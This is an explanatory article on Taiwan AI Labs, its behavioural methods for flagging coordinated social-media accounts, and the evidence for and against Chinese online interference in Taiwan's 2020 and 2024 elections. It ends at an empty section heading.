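# Taiwan AI Labs and information manipulation in Taiwan's 2020 election

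## What is Taiwan AI Labs, and why was manipulation feared in the 2020 election?

Taiwan AI Labs is a research organisation in Taipei that the software engineer Ethan Tu (杜奕瑾) founded in 2017. It works on medical imaging, speech recognition and language models. It also studies information manipulation, which means organised efforts to distort public discussion deceptively, even if individual messages are true. Its software searches social media for coordinated accounts, whose timing, targets or wording match closely enough to suggest that someone is directing them together.

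Taiwan elected a president and a legislature on 11 January 2020, after a campaign full of warnings about covert Chinese interference online. Taiwan AI Labs' detailed election findings are about the next national election, on 13 January 2024. No known report by the lab dates from the 2020 campaign.

### Ethan Tu, PTT and the early lab

In 1995 Tu, a second-year computer science student at National Taiwan University, set up a bulletin board on a personal computer in his dormitory. He already ran an official campus board but wanted a place for students that the university did not control. He called the new board PTT, after his nickname. This account comes from *#俄烏資訊戰 「PTT創世神」杜奕瑾談社群「協同性行為」管制措施*, 吳 and 陳's write-up of a 2022 radio interview with Tu. PTT grew into Taiwan's largest online forum. It is still text-based, and users elect the moderators of its boards.

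Tu also described in that interview how the forum's influence attracted paid campaigns. A public relations firm poses as an insider and posts a "leak", users argue about it, and friendly media report the argument as news. Some operators buy accounts or volume. None of this requires a foreign government, and a paid domestic campaign can look much like a covert Chinese one to someone reading the thread.

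Tu spent most of the years in between in the United States. According to a CV from the Smart City Summit & Expo, he led a programme at the National Institutes of Health from 2003 to 2006, then worked on Microsoft's Bing search engine and Cortana voice assistant until 2017. *講者介紹*, a speaker page from Taiwan's public broadcaster PTS, lists his Microsoft post as Asia-Pacific research director in the AI division.

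Elections do not seem to have been an early focus of the lab. About two years after it was founded, Tu told readers of Anue, a financial news site, that the lab was focusing on human-machine interfaces, medicine and smart cities. In December 2019, a month before the vote, Tsai and Hwang reported in *Taiwan AI Labs gives priority to medical care* that medicine came first. Taiwan Research Highlight listed online fake news among the problems that the lab's around a hundred engineers worked on during the COVID-19 pandemic.

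The lab's own account of its history is consistent with this. An unofficial copy of its history page lists a transport project for 2019 and mostly pandemic work for 2020, such as an X-ray tool for detecting pneumonia. A newer version dates the development of Infodemic, the lab's platform for tracking narratives and coordinated behaviour, to 2020–2023. The only election report on either page is about 2024. This is weak evidence, since a promotional history may omit studies that the lab ran but didn't advertise. Still, the lab publicised its 2024 report heavily, so it would be a little odd to leave out an earlier one.

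### Legal form and funding

Journalists disagree about what kind of organization Taiwan AI Labs is. Taipei Times (2024) called it Tu's "company", while Chen and Tseng called it a "private research group" in *Disinformation Influenced 3 Million Votes in Taiwan Elections*. Focus Taiwan's *'Troll groups' use missile alert debacle to influence election* (2024) called it "a government-backed research organization". The AI researcher Andrew Ng wrote in *Andrew Visits Taiwan AI Labs* that it had both government and private funding, but he did not say how much came from each.

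This matters because findings about Chinese interference tend to support the warnings of the Democratic Progressive Party (DPP), which is wary of Beijing and has held the presidency since 2016. They also embarrass the Kuomintang (KMT), the main opposition in 2020, which favours closer ties with China. A reader could reasonably ask whether a DPP government was paying for the research.

Early reports suggest that Taiwan AI Labs began with private money and official encouragement. *Plans for Taiwan AI Labs unveiled* (2017), from the government news service Taiwan Today, described the lab as "privately funded" by local companies and investors, including the chip designer MediaTek. The science minister, Chen Liang-gee, attended the launch, as did Audrey Tang, then a minister without portfolio. Chen spoke there of a budget of NT$5 billion (about US$166 million). Lin (2017), in *MOST strives to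 obtain NT$5B budget to construct crucial AI infrastructure*, shows that he was seeking this money for national AI servers, not for the lab.

Taiwan AI Labs calls itself Asia's first non-profit AI research organisation and says it launched in collaboration with the science ministry. In 2018 it set up five companies, in fields from speech recognition to genomics. It recruits through one of them, Yating Intelligence, a company limited by shares. 104 Job Bank's 2025 vacancies page, *Taiwan AI Labs_雅婷智慧股份有限公司*, carries both names and includes a sales post that involves preparing bids for government contracts and an engineering post for collecting text in bulk from news sites and social platforms. "Non-profit" and "company" can therefore both be accurate descriptions of different parts of the group.

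Only one government payment appears in a primary document. *一一四年度補助案成果報告書*, a report to the foreign ministry by the Taiwan AI Development Foundation (台灣人工智慧發展基金會), which Tu chairs, accounts for a subsidy of NT$80,499 (roughly US$2,600). The money paid for one person to attend a cybersecurity conference in Tel Aviv in December 2025, almost six years after the 2020 vote. The foundation is a separate body from the lab.

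No accounts or donor list for the lab have come to light, so "privately funded" is a fair description only of how it began. "Government-backed" is fair in the sense that ministers supported the project, but it is unproven that the state paid for the election research. PTS also lists Tu as a board member of the state's cultural content agency and an adviser to government technology programmes. These ties are a reason to examine the lab's evidence carefully, but they don't show whether it is sound.

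### The candidates and the result

Tsai Ing-wen of the DPP, president since 2016, ran for a second term. Her main opponent was Han Kuo-yu of the KMT, the populist mayor of the southern city of Kaohsiung. James Soong of the small People First Party finished a distant third.

Relations with China dominated the campaign. The KMT wanted warmer economic and cultural ties, including trade pacts and a proposed peace treaty, according to *From the Professional Technology Temple*, an essay for The Ballot that Taipei journalist Nick Aspinwall wrote a month after the vote. The DPP deeply distrusted the People's Republic, which claims Taiwan but has never ruled it. Tsai would not engage with Beijing without a guarantee of Taiwan's autonomy, and Beijing saw this as close to a declaration of independence.

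A year earlier, Tsai had looked likely to lose. Her party did so badly in the November 2018 local elections that she resigned as its chair. Han won Kaohsiung, a DPP stronghold, in the same elections. In January 2019, China's leader, Xi Jinping, proposed unification under "one country, two systems", the formula Beijing applies to Hong Kong. Mass protests broke out in Hong Kong that summer. Tsai backed the protesters, presented Hong Kong as a warning to Taiwan, and led the polls for months before election day.

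Tsai won 57.13% of the vote, about 8.17 million ballots, to Han's 38.61%. The DPP also kept control of the legislature with 61 of its 113 seats, seven fewer than before, while the KMT took 38. Tsai was far more popular than her party. On the party-list ballot, where people vote for a party and not a person, the DPP barely beat the KMT, 33.98% to 33.36%.

### Why people expected interference

Beijing had an obvious motive for manipulation and was already pressuring Taiwan openly. After the DPP took power in 2016, China cut official contacts, drew away several of Taiwan's few diplomatic allies and sent military aircraft near the island. *Taiwan's War on Fake News Is Hitting the Wrong Targets* (Aspinwall, 2020) traces propaganda across the strait back to the loudspeakers and billboards that the two governments once aimed at each other between China's Fujian province and the Taiwanese island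 of Kinmen, about a mile apart.

The worry became more specific after the 2018 local elections. A June 2019 report described a Facebook group, run by administrators in China, that had supported Han's campaign for mayor. That summer the *Financial Times* reported that outlets of the Want Want China Times group, which covered Han favorably, took instructions from the Chinese government's Taiwan Affairs Office. Want Want called the story fake news and said it would sue. In November 2019 Wang Liqiang, a self-described defecting Chinese spy, said in Australia that Beijing was working to defeat Tsai. His claims dominated the news for weeks of the campaign, though Taiwanese investigators later found them not credible.

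People also remembered the 2016 American election and feared a Russian-style operation. Taiwanese law added to the worry by barring the media from publishing polls in the last ten days before the vote, which would make a late swing harder to see. The government had already begun preparing. A cabinet task force on disinformation made its public debut in 2018, and the legislature passed laws on the subject in 2019 (Yu, 2024, *Taiwan Counters FIMI*).

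Alarm about Chinese manipulation in Taiwan's 2018 elections went beyond the evidence. Lee Foster of the cybersecurity firm FireEye studied those elections and told Aspinwall that he had not seen much suspected Chinese activity of the kind seen from Russia and Iran. He added that many Chinese internet users defend their government without being asked. Experts Aspinwall consulted thought Chinese influence was unlikely to have played a significant part in the DPP's defeat, since voters had plenty of domestic grievances. People therefore feared manipulation in 2020 because China had a clear motive and some documented influence over Taiwanese media, but there was much less proof of covert campaigns on social media.

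### The Osaka airport rumour

A case from September 2018 shaped the debate more than any other. A typhoon had stranded travellers at Kansai International Airport, near Osaka in Japan, and a post on PTT falsely claimed that the Chinese embassy had sent buses to rescue the Taiwanese among them. Media in both Taiwan and China repeated the claim, including the Chinese state tabloid *Global Times*. The story made Taiwan's diplomats look useless, and people directed their anger at Su Chii-cherng, who headed Taiwan's representative office in Osaka. Su killed himself eight days later.

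Many Taiwanese outlets, citing the Japanese broadcaster NHK, reported that pressure from the false story had driven him to it. His widow disputed this, saying he had feared humiliation by his superiors.

The search for the post's author went wrong early. Internet users said they had traced the post to an IP address in China, and angry officials began calling it a Chinese plant. In October, weeks before the local elections, Chen Ming-chi, deputy minister of the Mainland Affairs Council, which handles Taiwan's China policy, said the post came from "a content farm in Shanghai", meaning a website that mass-produces or copies articles for traffic. Chen later told Aspinwall that he had relied on what was public at the time, which was Taiwanese media coverage citing a report on guancha.cn, a Shanghai-based site. If so, he seems to have mistaken a site that carried the story for its source.

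In December 2018 a court in Nantou County, in central Taiwan, identified a Taiwanese university student as the source of the original post. Three months later, Tsai was still citing the case in an interview as an example of fake news from China. A second domestic link emerged in December 2019, when a prominent DPP supporter known online as Slow Yang faced charges in Taipei of hiring internet trolls to attack Su's office. According to Aspinwall, the officials who had blamed China had neither published evidence nor corrected themselves by January 2020.

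Finding a rumour is therefore a different task from finding its author. Fact-checkers quickly showed that no Chinese buses had rescued anyone, because they could check the claim against events at the airport. Attribution, which means identifying who runs or pays for an operation, took months and a court case, and the first public answer was wrong.

The content of the post did not show who was behind it either. Jessica Drun, of the Center for Advanced China Research, pointed out that it suited a line Beijing likes to promote, that the DPP is not fit to govern. A recurring storyline like this, supported by many separate messages, is called a narrative. Chinese state media had good reason to spread the Osaka story once it existed, and they did, but this does not mean they created it. The same caution applies to the lab's later work. Taipei Times (2023) describes what the lab calls "troll groups",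 clusters of accounts whose activity is suspiciously synchronised and which repeated the narratives of Chinese state media before the 2024 vote. This repetition could mean that Beijing directed the accounts or that people in Taiwan were imitating state media.

Tu avoids using AI to rule on truth, which he considers dangerous. In Taiwan FactCheck Center's *#俄烏資訊戰 AI輔助辨識假訊息 PTT創世神杜奕瑾*, he explains that the lab looks at how accounts behave and how messages spread. He looks for accounts that are quiet most of the time, then push similar messages together at a critical moment. That approach could, in principle, have flagged the trolls that Slow Yang allegedly hired. It would have been much less useful for detecting a lone student with one false post, and the pattern alone would not have identified anyone by name in either case.

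### Where voters met political messages, and what outsiders could see

Taiwanese voters saw political messages on different platforms depending on their age. PTT drew mostly young men, according to The Ballot, while older voters tended to use Facebook and LINE, a messaging app similar to WhatsApp. Popular YouTube personalities reached a broad audience.

PTT was the easiest of these to study. Its discussions are text on open boards, so researchers could collect posts and replies in bulk and compare when accounts were active and what they wrote. Researchers could also inspect YouTube's public videos and comments, although speech takes more work to analyse than text.

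Researchers could see only part of Facebook. They could follow public pages and groups, and for years many did so with CrowdTangle, a tool from Facebook's parent company Meta that, as GIJN notes, was due to close in August 2024. They could not see closed groups, private messages, or the company's internal records of who had registered an account and from where, which are the sort of evidence usually needed for attribution.

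LINE was the hardest platform to study. Much of its political traffic moved through closed chat groups, often set up by supporters of a candidate or cause, and outsiders saw only what members chose to pass on. The National Endowment for Democracy's *Ethan Tu and Billion Lee on How Taiwan's Civil Society Collaborates* describes how Cofacts, a volunteer fact-checking project, works around this with a chatbot and crowdsourced checking. But the reports over-represent messages that someone found doubtful, and they rarely show who sent a message first. In January 2020, a researcher could have counted suspicious accounts on PTT fairly thoroughly and still have known very little about what older voters were reading in their family chats.

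## What did Taiwan AI Labs report, and how does it find coordinated accounts?

No Taiwan AI Labs report on the 2020 election has been found in English or Chinese, so the lab can't be credited with an account total, a list of narratives or a finding about China for that campaign. Tu and his colleagues explained their method between 2022 and 2024.

The closest thing to work from 2020 is about the pandemic, which reached Taiwan ten days after the vote. Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, head of the World Health Organization, complained that many Taiwanese users were abusing him on Twitter. Tu told a forum in March 2023 that the lab had examined fake accounts attacking Tedros, according to Taiwan FactCheck Center. Tu concluded that the accounts were clearly not Taiwanese because their behaviour was 45.07% similar and they followed Chinese politicians and media. This evidence is at most suggestive, since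 many people in Taiwan also follow Chinese media.

The lab's first known study of PTT came later. In his August 2022 radio interview, which Taiwan FactCheck Center transcribed in full, Tu said the lab had studied coordinated accounts on the forum during the pandemic. He said it released the account list and the method in November 2021, but no copy of that release has been found. His interviewer, Hwang Chao-hwei, later became the lab's chief executive.

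### The total of 31,278 accounts

In December 2023, according to Taipei Times, Hwang said the lab had been monitoring the main platforms since 2020, along with 31,278 troll accounts that had similar activation dates, content and comments. This is a running total after almost four years that included the pandemic, a set of referendums, the war in Ukraine and a round of local elections, so it doesn't show how many of the accounts existed in January 2020. Monitoring that began in 2020 could have covered only the last ten days of the 2020 election campaign.

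Many of the accounts may have entered the lab's data much later. The *2024 Taiwan Presidential Election Information Manipulation AI Observation Report* (2024), a weekly report covering 30 December 2023 to 6 January 2024, profiles three large Facebook groups that all appear to have become active on 6 September 2023. For one of them, the lab links the date to the presidential bid of the businessman Terry Gou. But the three groups have quite different politics, so they are unlikely to have all started on the same day. The lab does not publish its collection dates, but more likely its data for this election begin then.

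### Why the lab looks at behaviour

Tu prefers to study behaviour partly because of PTT, which he founded on what he calls "equality of voice", the idea that each person's opinion should carry the same weight. Someone who posts through a hundred accounts breaks that rule even if every post is true, whereas a single user with an unpopular or mistaken opinion does not. Tu objects to paid messages that pass for public opinion, but not to open advertising.

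Tu also distrusts content moderation. In 2021 the lab began asking Taiwanese users to submit posts that Facebook had removed, and he said that 98% of them should have stayed up. The contributors were volunteers, many of them presumably annoyed with Facebook, so the real share of wrongful removals may be a lot lower. In Focus Taiwan's *AI needed to combat disinformation as it moves to video* (2024), he said that fact-checking leads to arguments about free speech and about what counts as a fact. He would rather disclose manipulation and let people judge. He opposes deleting even the accounts the lab flags, and suggests asking their owners to verify themselves.

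### How the software groups accounts

The lab first collects news articles, along with posts and comments from Facebook, YouTube, TikTok and PTT. It then groups the coverage and discussion of each piece of news into an event. One event in late November 2023 was the collapse of talks between the KMT and the Taiwan People's Party (TPP), a newer third party, about a joint presidential ticket. The lab counted 810,254 posts and comments on it and assigned 14,707 of them, or 1.82%, to troll groups.

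The next step is to find accounts that keep turning up together. Tu said in the 2022 interview that the lab measures this with the phi coefficient, a standard statistic for how closely two yes-or-no variables match. For two accounts, the usual formula is:

φ = (ad − bc) / √[(a + b)(c + d)(a + c)(b + d)]

Here *a* is the number of threads where both accounts commented, *b* and *c* are the numbers where only one or the other did, and *d* is the number where neither did. A score of 0 means that the accounts' choices of threads are unrelated, and 1 means that they commented on exactly the same threads.

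Tu said ordinary PTT users score about 0.02, while accounts in the two largest clusters scored 0.35. If there were 1,000 threads and two accounts each commented in 50 of them, they would share three or four threads at a score of 0.02 and about 19 at 0.35. That is a lot of overlap, though each account would still comment in about 31 threads without the other.

Tu put the probability of a 0.35 score at 1.9 in a million, assuming a normal distribution, and called this rarer than being struck by lightning. It is slightly more common by the odds he gave for lightning, one in 700,000 to one in a million. The number of comparisons is a larger problem, because ten thousand active accounts form about 50 million pairs, and roughly 95 of those would reach that score by luck alone. Luck would poorly explain the clusters of nearly a hundred accounts that the lab found. But users don't pick threads at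 random, and people with the same interests will overlap far more than a chance model predicts.

The software therefore looks at other signals, including working hours, repeated wording and how early an account joins a thread. In the 2022 study, one cluster was active from 11 a.m. to 8 p.m., Monday to Thursday, and another from 8 a.m. to 5 p.m. on Wednesdays and Thursdays. Both promoted the claim that Ukraine was using "emotional blackmail", for example when it urged the Taiwanese computer maker Asus to stop supplying Russia. Tu suspected that public relations firms rotate their accounts to avoid detection, which would explain the unusual schedules.

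The way messages spread can also help identify coordinated accounts. Tu told Taiwan FactCheck Center that pro-Russian messages usually began with a post from an obscure "amplifier" account, which thousands of other accounts then reposted. Ukrainian messages spread more loosely, through jokes and memes that well-known people made and the public passed on.

After identifying clusters of accounts, the lab works out whom they target and what they argue, and sorts their tactics under five headings: dismiss, distort, distract, dismay and divide. A language model, Taiwan LLM, writes the summaries, although Tu himself warned in 2023 that ChatGPT confidently produces nonsense. The weekly report needs checking, since its English edition translates 阿北 ("uncle"), a nickname for the TPP's candidate Ko Wen-je, as "Ah-Bian", the nickname of a former DPP president.

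Finally, the lab compares the clusters' messages with those of five Chinese state outlets: *People's Daily*, Haiwainet, Xinhua, *Global Times* and China Central Television. It gave two Facebook groups similarity scores of 42.6% and 37.2%. The lab does not explain in the report how it calculated these scores or give a comparison score for ordinary KMT supporters, so it is hard to know whether the scores are high.

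### One week before the 2024 vote

For the week to 6 January 2024, the lab reported 3,495 troll accounts and 2,232,393 posts and comments across 1,271 events. The troll accounts wrote 41,733 of these posts and comments, a troll volume of 1.87%. That is about 12 per account, or one or two a day over eight days. Some accounts may have posted much more, but most political enthusiasts could match the average.

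The same report contains a smaller data set, in which 3,279 troll accounts posted 35,895 of 1,488,050 comments (2.4%). The lab doesn't explain how the two sets relate.

Although the overall share was low, troll groups wrote 20.92% of the comments the lab collected from President Tsai's Facebook page. On the pages of the three candidates, the shares were 7.04% for Lai Ching-te of the DPP, 2.85% for Ko and 1.76% for Hou Yu-ih of the KMT. Two groups totalling 609 accounts wrote 81% of the troll comments on Tsai's page, or about one in six of all comments collected there. If the lab classified the accounts correctly, the comments would have given readers a badly distorted picture of how the public felt about her.

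The groups differed widely in size and politics:

| Group | Accounts | Main messages |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Facebook #61009 | 439 | A vote for Lai means war; DPP corruption |
| Facebook #61019 | 170 | Attacks on the DPP, some on the KMT |
| Facebook #61007 | 575 | Shared links criticising the Chinese Communist Party |
| PTT #60004 | 156 | The DPP governs badly; the economy is weak |
| TikTok #74001 | 55 | Laughing emojis; "Vote for Ko Wen-je" |
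| TikTok #74034 | 3 | Cheers for Ko |

### Could ordinary supporters look the same?

Unconnected users could probably produce some of these patterns. TikTok #74034 consists of three accounts that mostly posted encouragement for Ko around noon on weekdays. One person could be running all three, but three fans posting on their lunch breaks would look the same. PTT #60004 was active during office hours, which would fit a paid team but also many people who read forums at work.

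News events can also lead unconnected users to post at the same time. Tu told the 2023 forum that coordinated accounts on PTT during the pandemic "went to work" from 9.30 a.m. to 5 p.m. and were busiest at 2 p.m., when the government held its daily briefing. But anyone following the briefing would have had a reason to comment then. To show coordination, the lab would need to compare these accounts with other users discussing the same briefing, rather than with an average for all of PTT.

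The mixed messages in Facebook #61019 are another warning sign. The group's largest theme, at 23.3%, was a call to "take down the DPP". Another 9.1% accused the KMT of scams, and 7.4% urged people to choose the right person and support "Taiwan team", which sounds like praise for the DPP. The lab interprets attacks on both parties as an attempt to divide Taiwanese society. But the software may have put rival partisans in one group because they argue on the same pages at the same times.

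Tu acknowledges that paid marketing is a problem. He said in 2022 that some clusters on PTT promoted products and entertainment programmes. He counts these as true positives, since somebody was paying for the volume of posts, but they mean that finding a cluster does not show a political motive. By January 2024 he was more confident about who was behind some accounts. Chung, in *AI Labs reports surge in disinformation*, reported him as saying that AI had shown which accounts public relations firms owned, and that many took orders from a "commander" account. The weekly report names no firm and presents no ownership records.

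Wang Ming-hung, a computer scientist at Feng Chia University, had similar difficulties with PTT accounts from the 2018 Taipei mayoral race. He presented the work at a conference that 劉 covered in *【IORG研究】運用資訊科學 專家分析社群帳號活動*. Many accounts replied to posts within ten minutes and wrote more than 10,000 replies in six months, or about 55 a day, far above the average in the lab's 2024 sample. Wang also noticed one account active only on weekdays and another only at weekends. He judged that both belonged to one user, who had switched accounts after a ban.

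Some of the accounts Wang examined shared an IP address, the number that identifies an internet connection, and he inferred that one person was using several of them. A shared address is more direct evidence than matching hours, although people in a dormitory or office can also share one. Neither Wang's results as reported nor the lab's weekly report includes an error rate. The lab's report also has no full account list or code, so outsiders can't sample the flagged accounts and check how many belong to ordinary people.

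The lab compares clusters with average users and finds that accounts in the clusters comment more and repeat themselves more. Tu also said that the accounts pushing Ukraine stories on PTT overlapped with those the lab had flagged during the pandemic. A shared hobby is less likely to explain this overlap, though committed opponents of the government may well move from one controversy to the next together.

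The evidence of coordination is much stronger when accounts show no ordinary activity. On 9 January 2024 the researcher Austin Wang exposed a large set of YouTube accounts posting "The Secret History of Tsai Ing-wen", a series of apparently AI-generated videos attacking the president. The lab then checked the accounts and found that most had been created between 5 and 8 January and had uploaded nothing else, which is seldom true of fans' accounts.

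### From coordination to China

In 2022 Tu objected to the popular label "fifty-cent army", which implies that commenters take Chinese money, because he had no evidence of payment. "We are not the National Security Bureau," he said. He also said that agreeing with Beijing does not prove that someone works for it.

He went further in March 2024, when a moderator at Columbia University asked him whether China could be identified as the source of the troll activity. Focus Taiwan reported that he said it could, because the accounts echoed Chinese state media and many emphasised China's military strength. This evidence does not meet his own 2022 standard. Connecting the accounts to Beijing would require something like payment records or the platforms' internal data.

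The lab's list of state-media narratives makes false matches likely, because it includes complaints an opposition voter might make about egg and electricity shortages, DPP corruption and the economy. It also includes "Taiwan is a part of China", which few Taiwanese commenters would write by accident, but the lab recorded nothing under that narrative for the group PTT #60004 in any of the four months it covered. In December 2023, the claim that the DPP governed badly made up 33.8% of the group's messages, while the claim that the party was leading Taiwan into military danger made up 5.3%.

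Timing can also suggest that Beijing did not start a story. In early January 2024, Taipei Times reported the lab's claim that Chinese official media had pushed a controversy over the Taiwanese vaccine maker Medigen, and that influence operations quickly picked it up. In the weekly report's chronology, however, KMT legislators held a press conference about DPP members' Medigen shares on 2 January, troll groups on PTT took up the issue, and Chinese state media followed on 3 January. The trolls and the state media may both have been repeating a story that the KMT had started.

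Some of the lab's own findings do not fit a Chinese operation. Facebook #61007 shared 242 links between September and December, more than any other group, and the links mainly criticised the Chinese Communist Party. The most active YouTube group in the second week of December 2023 favoured the DPP or attacked its opponents. The lab deserves credit for publishing these results, which are a good reason not to treat its total troll volume as a measure of Chinese activity.

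The lab's statements about one late incident are also hard to reconcile. On 9 January 2024 the government sent a phone alert about a Chinese satellite launch, which the English text wrongly called a missile. The lab's weekly report describes fake accounts using the alert to promote the government and the ruling party. The next day, Tu told a forum that suspicious accounts were mainly criticising the government's policy towards China. He may have been talking about different accounts, but neither statement makes that clear.

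### Pelosi's visit and the 3 million votes

Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan in August 2022. Tu told the 2023 forum that only one in four online messages about the visit came from a real account. The lab had found 2,581 coordinated accounts that wrote 18,814 posts.

If those posts were three quarters of the discussion, the total was only about 25,000 messages. That seems far too small for one of the year's biggest stories, given that the lab collected over two million items in a single week of the 2024 campaign. Tu may have had a narrow sample in mind, such as particular threads or posts taking China's side. Without the total, nobody can compare his 75% with the 1.87% from January 2024 or conclude that manipulation fell by a factor of 40.

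The claim about votes is weaker still. Just after the 2024 election, Chen and Tseng reported the lab's estimate that disinformation had influenced around 3 million votes, which would be more than one in five of the roughly 14 million cast. No method for the estimate has been found. "Influenced" could mean that people saw a false message, believed it, or changed their vote because of it, and the number would be very different for each. Counting troll comments can't confirm the estimate, because it doesn't show who read them or how those readers would otherwise have voted.

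In *AI Disinformation Attacks and Taiwan's Responses during the 2024 Presidential Election*, Hung, Fu and colleagues (2024) drew partly on the lab's data but reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They wrote that false information does not affect political decisions in the short term but shapes debate about national identity and relations with China in the long term. Their study reviewed news reports and other organisations' findings and did not measure voters' choices, so it doesn't show that there was no effect. A credible estimate would need something like a survey that followed the same voters through the campaign and recorded what they had seen.

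## What did other investigators find about Chinese involvement in 2020?

Four research teams published detailed studies of online manipulation around the 2020 election. All four found material that suited Beijing, and some of it clearly came from China. The teams disagreed about how much came from China, and most of their evidence that the Chinese government directed it is indirect.

Stanford FSI published *Taiwan Election*, a post by the university's Internet Observatory, ten days after the vote. In August, Monaco, Smith and Studdart (2020) reported joint research by the network-analysis firm Graphika, the Institute for the Future and the International Republican Institute in *Detecting Digital Fingerprints*. The Atlantic Council published *Chinese Messaging Across the Strait* (2020) in December. In January 2021, Puma Shen, a criminologist who heads the Taipei research group Doublethink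 Lab, published the journal paper *中國認知領域作戰模型初探* (2021).

Stanford FSI, Shen, and Monaco and colleagues do not mention Taiwan AI Labs, and the Atlantic Council did not use the lab's work for its findings on Facebook, YouTube and PTT. This is unsurprising because all four studies came before the lab's first known release about coordinated accounts, in November 2021.

### What counts as evidence

A shared narrative is the weakest evidence of Chinese involvement, since people can agree with Beijing without working for it. Taiwan AI Labs' later comparison of troll groups with Chinese state media provides this kind of evidence.

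Language is a somewhat better clue. People in China write simplified characters and usually type in pinyin, which spells words in Roman letters. Taiwanese people write traditional characters and mostly type with a different set of phonetic symbols. Monaco and colleagues found a content farm headline from October 2019, supposedly quoting Taiwanese media, with the pinyin "kong'bu" in place of the characters for "terror". They reasonably took this as a sign of a foreign writer. But the content farm was based in Malaysia, where Chinese-language schools also teach pinyin and simplified characters, so the slip doesn't point specifically to China. Working hours are even less useful, because Taiwan, China and Malaysia share a time zone.

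Technical traces can be much stronger evidence of Chinese involvement. 何, in *【資安團隊TeamT5專訪】中國資訊戰手法升級 「駭客加入戰局」偵測難度高*, describes a July 2020 case that the Taiwanese security firm TeamT5 investigated. Several PTT accounts posted about alleged hacks of Juiker, a messaging app that many government offices used, and of Taiwan's main weapons research institute. TeamT5 found that someone had taken control of about 50 PTT accounts and at least 20 Taiwanese IP addresses. Some owners watched their accounts post without their input. At least one address matched that of a machine that a China-backed hacking group used to relay traffic. The group had attacked Taiwanese technology companies in 2017.

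That is unlikely to be the work of enthusiastic supporters of Beijing. But the link to China may rest on a single matching address, and another group could have broken into the same machine. The case also dates from six months after the election, so it isn't evidence that anyone used this method during the campaign. It does show how easily a hijacked account could mislead a researcher, since the account would have a real owner, a long history and a Taiwanese address.

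Platforms have the best technical evidence, such as login and registration records. In August 2019 Twitter linked 936 accounts to the Chinese state, and Facebook linked a much smaller set of accounts, pages and groups to people associated with the Chinese government. These operations were mainly about the Hong Kong protests. Researchers could study the tweets Twitter released but had to trust the company about who wrote them.

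Proof of payment or command is even stronger evidence, and most of the proof that was public in 2020 concerned traditional media. Reuters reported in 2019 that the Chinese government had secretly paid at least five Taiwanese media groups for articles. Shen cites a price of NT$130,000 (about US$4,300) for two of the articles.

Some specialists wrongly traced the Osaka airport rumour to China. In December 2018, a court identified a Taiwanese student as its source. Yet Monaco and colleagues wrote in 2020 that a PTT user with a Chinese IP address had started it, and Shen traced it to a few accounts belonging to a television station in Hainan, in southern China.

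### Doublethink Lab's four modes

Shen worked from about 320,000 records dating from May 2019 to January 2020. They covered news sites, Facebook, YouTube, PTT, LINE and several Chinese platforms. He lists unusual patterns first and only then asks whether China caused them, because the Taiwanese parties' own online operatives could have produced the same patterns. Drawing on interviews and press investigations as well, he divides Chinese operations into four modes:

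- In the propaganda mode, Chinese officials get their message into established Taiwanese media through payments, business interests or instructions.
- In the pink mode, named after China's young online nationalists, the "little pinks", Chinese users post false stories themselves, without Taiwanese go-betweens.
- In the content farm mode, websites mass-produce articles or videos and rely on paid sharers or YouTube's recommendations to spread them.
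- In the collaboration mode, Taiwanese parties, associations or businesspeople with ties to Beijing both make and spread the material.

The evidence for the pink mode is fairly direct. On 6 December 2019, members of Chinese chat groups began discussing how to fake an appeal for help from Hong Kong residents to Taiwan's government. The story spread from Weibo, a Chinese platform similar to Twitter, to other Chinese forums and then to Taiwanese LINE groups. Three days later, a forged letter appeared in which Taiwan's justice ministry refused the request. The story therefore came from China, but the people who made it up may have acted without orders. 張哲誠, an analyst at TeamT5, told 何 that Chinese internet users carried out most of the attacks by China's supposed troll armies spontaneously.

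The collaboration mode is the hardest to classify as Chinese involvement. Shen's examples include free almanacs, made and distributed by Taiwanese people, that called Han a prodigy and discussed China taking Taiwan by force. Before calling this a Chinese operation, one would want to know what these people received from Beijing in return, which friendly contacts or business ties don't establish.

Doublethink Lab used the same four modes in *Deafening Whispers*, a longer report that it presented in October 2020 and released in full in May 2021. According to Axios' *Beijing flooded Taiwan with coronavirus disinformation*, the researchers traced false posts to coordinated activity by the Chinese party-state. Shen, however, told Taiwan FactCheck Center that China's approach was decentralised, with many official units and private contractors producing scattered, disjointed attacks.

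### Content farms

For the joint study, Monaco and colleagues collected 139,538 Facebook posts from pages promoting Qiqi News, a content farm network based in Malaysia. The posts go back to December 2014, and very few concern the election. Only 2,843 used terms related to Taiwan, and 399 of those date from October 2019 to January 2020. The network's Taiwan stories tended to praise Han and criticise Tsai.

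The evidence that the pages were coordinated is strong. Their websites had the same design and shared Google Analytics accounts, which owners use to measure traffic, and one story appeared on seven Facebook pages within two minutes. The evidence that China directed them is weaker. Qiqi often copied Chinese state media, and accounts that Twitter attributed to the Chinese state linked to Qiqi's sites 135 times. But nearly all of the 43 linked articles that survive are spam about food or lifestyle.

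In the Institute for the Future study *Detecting Digital Fingerprints* (2020), Monaco and colleagues found little evidence that Qiqi actively spread a high volume of election disinformation. The study's announcement makes a stronger claim, describing a series of campaigns against the election and Taiwan's pandemic response by domestic actors and others linked to the Chinese Communist Party.

Advertising money could explain much of this activity. The Taiwanese investigative outlet The Reporter traced the sites to Evan Lee, a businessman in Malaysia whose platform paid people to share articles. Shen joined one of its chat groups, where some members earned up to NT$60,000 (about US$2,000) a month. After Facebook restricted the links in November 2019, many page owners left the business, and a page with 80,000 followers sold for about US$2,000. Shen concluded that these owners had no strong political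 views. There is good evidence that people were paid, but the money came from a content farm, and none of these studies traced it to Beijing.

The Atlantic Council found a firmer connection to China for two Facebook pages. One of them, 兩岸頭條 ("Headlines Across the Strait"), had about 754,000 followers and presented itself as a Taiwanese news outlet. It belonged to a video brand of a company in Jiangsu, China, whose majority shareholder, according to company records, was a Chinese energy group. The group's chairman held an important position in a national political advisory body. The evidence shows Chinese ownership and a looser tie to the party-state, but not that officials chose what the page published.

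The page's reach was also smaller than its follower count suggests. A misleading post from July 2019, which used the killing of a police officer to attack Tsai, had 588 engagements by November 2020, fewer than one per thousand followers. Shen found similarly low engagement when he followed a rumour that Chen Chu, a former DPP mayor of Kaohsiung, had taken bribes. A content farm also called 兩岸頭條 rewrote the rumour, and users pasted it into 115 Facebook groups. The pages and groups involved had 4.18 million likes between them, but the posts received fewer than 7,000.

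### Fans or foreign operatives?

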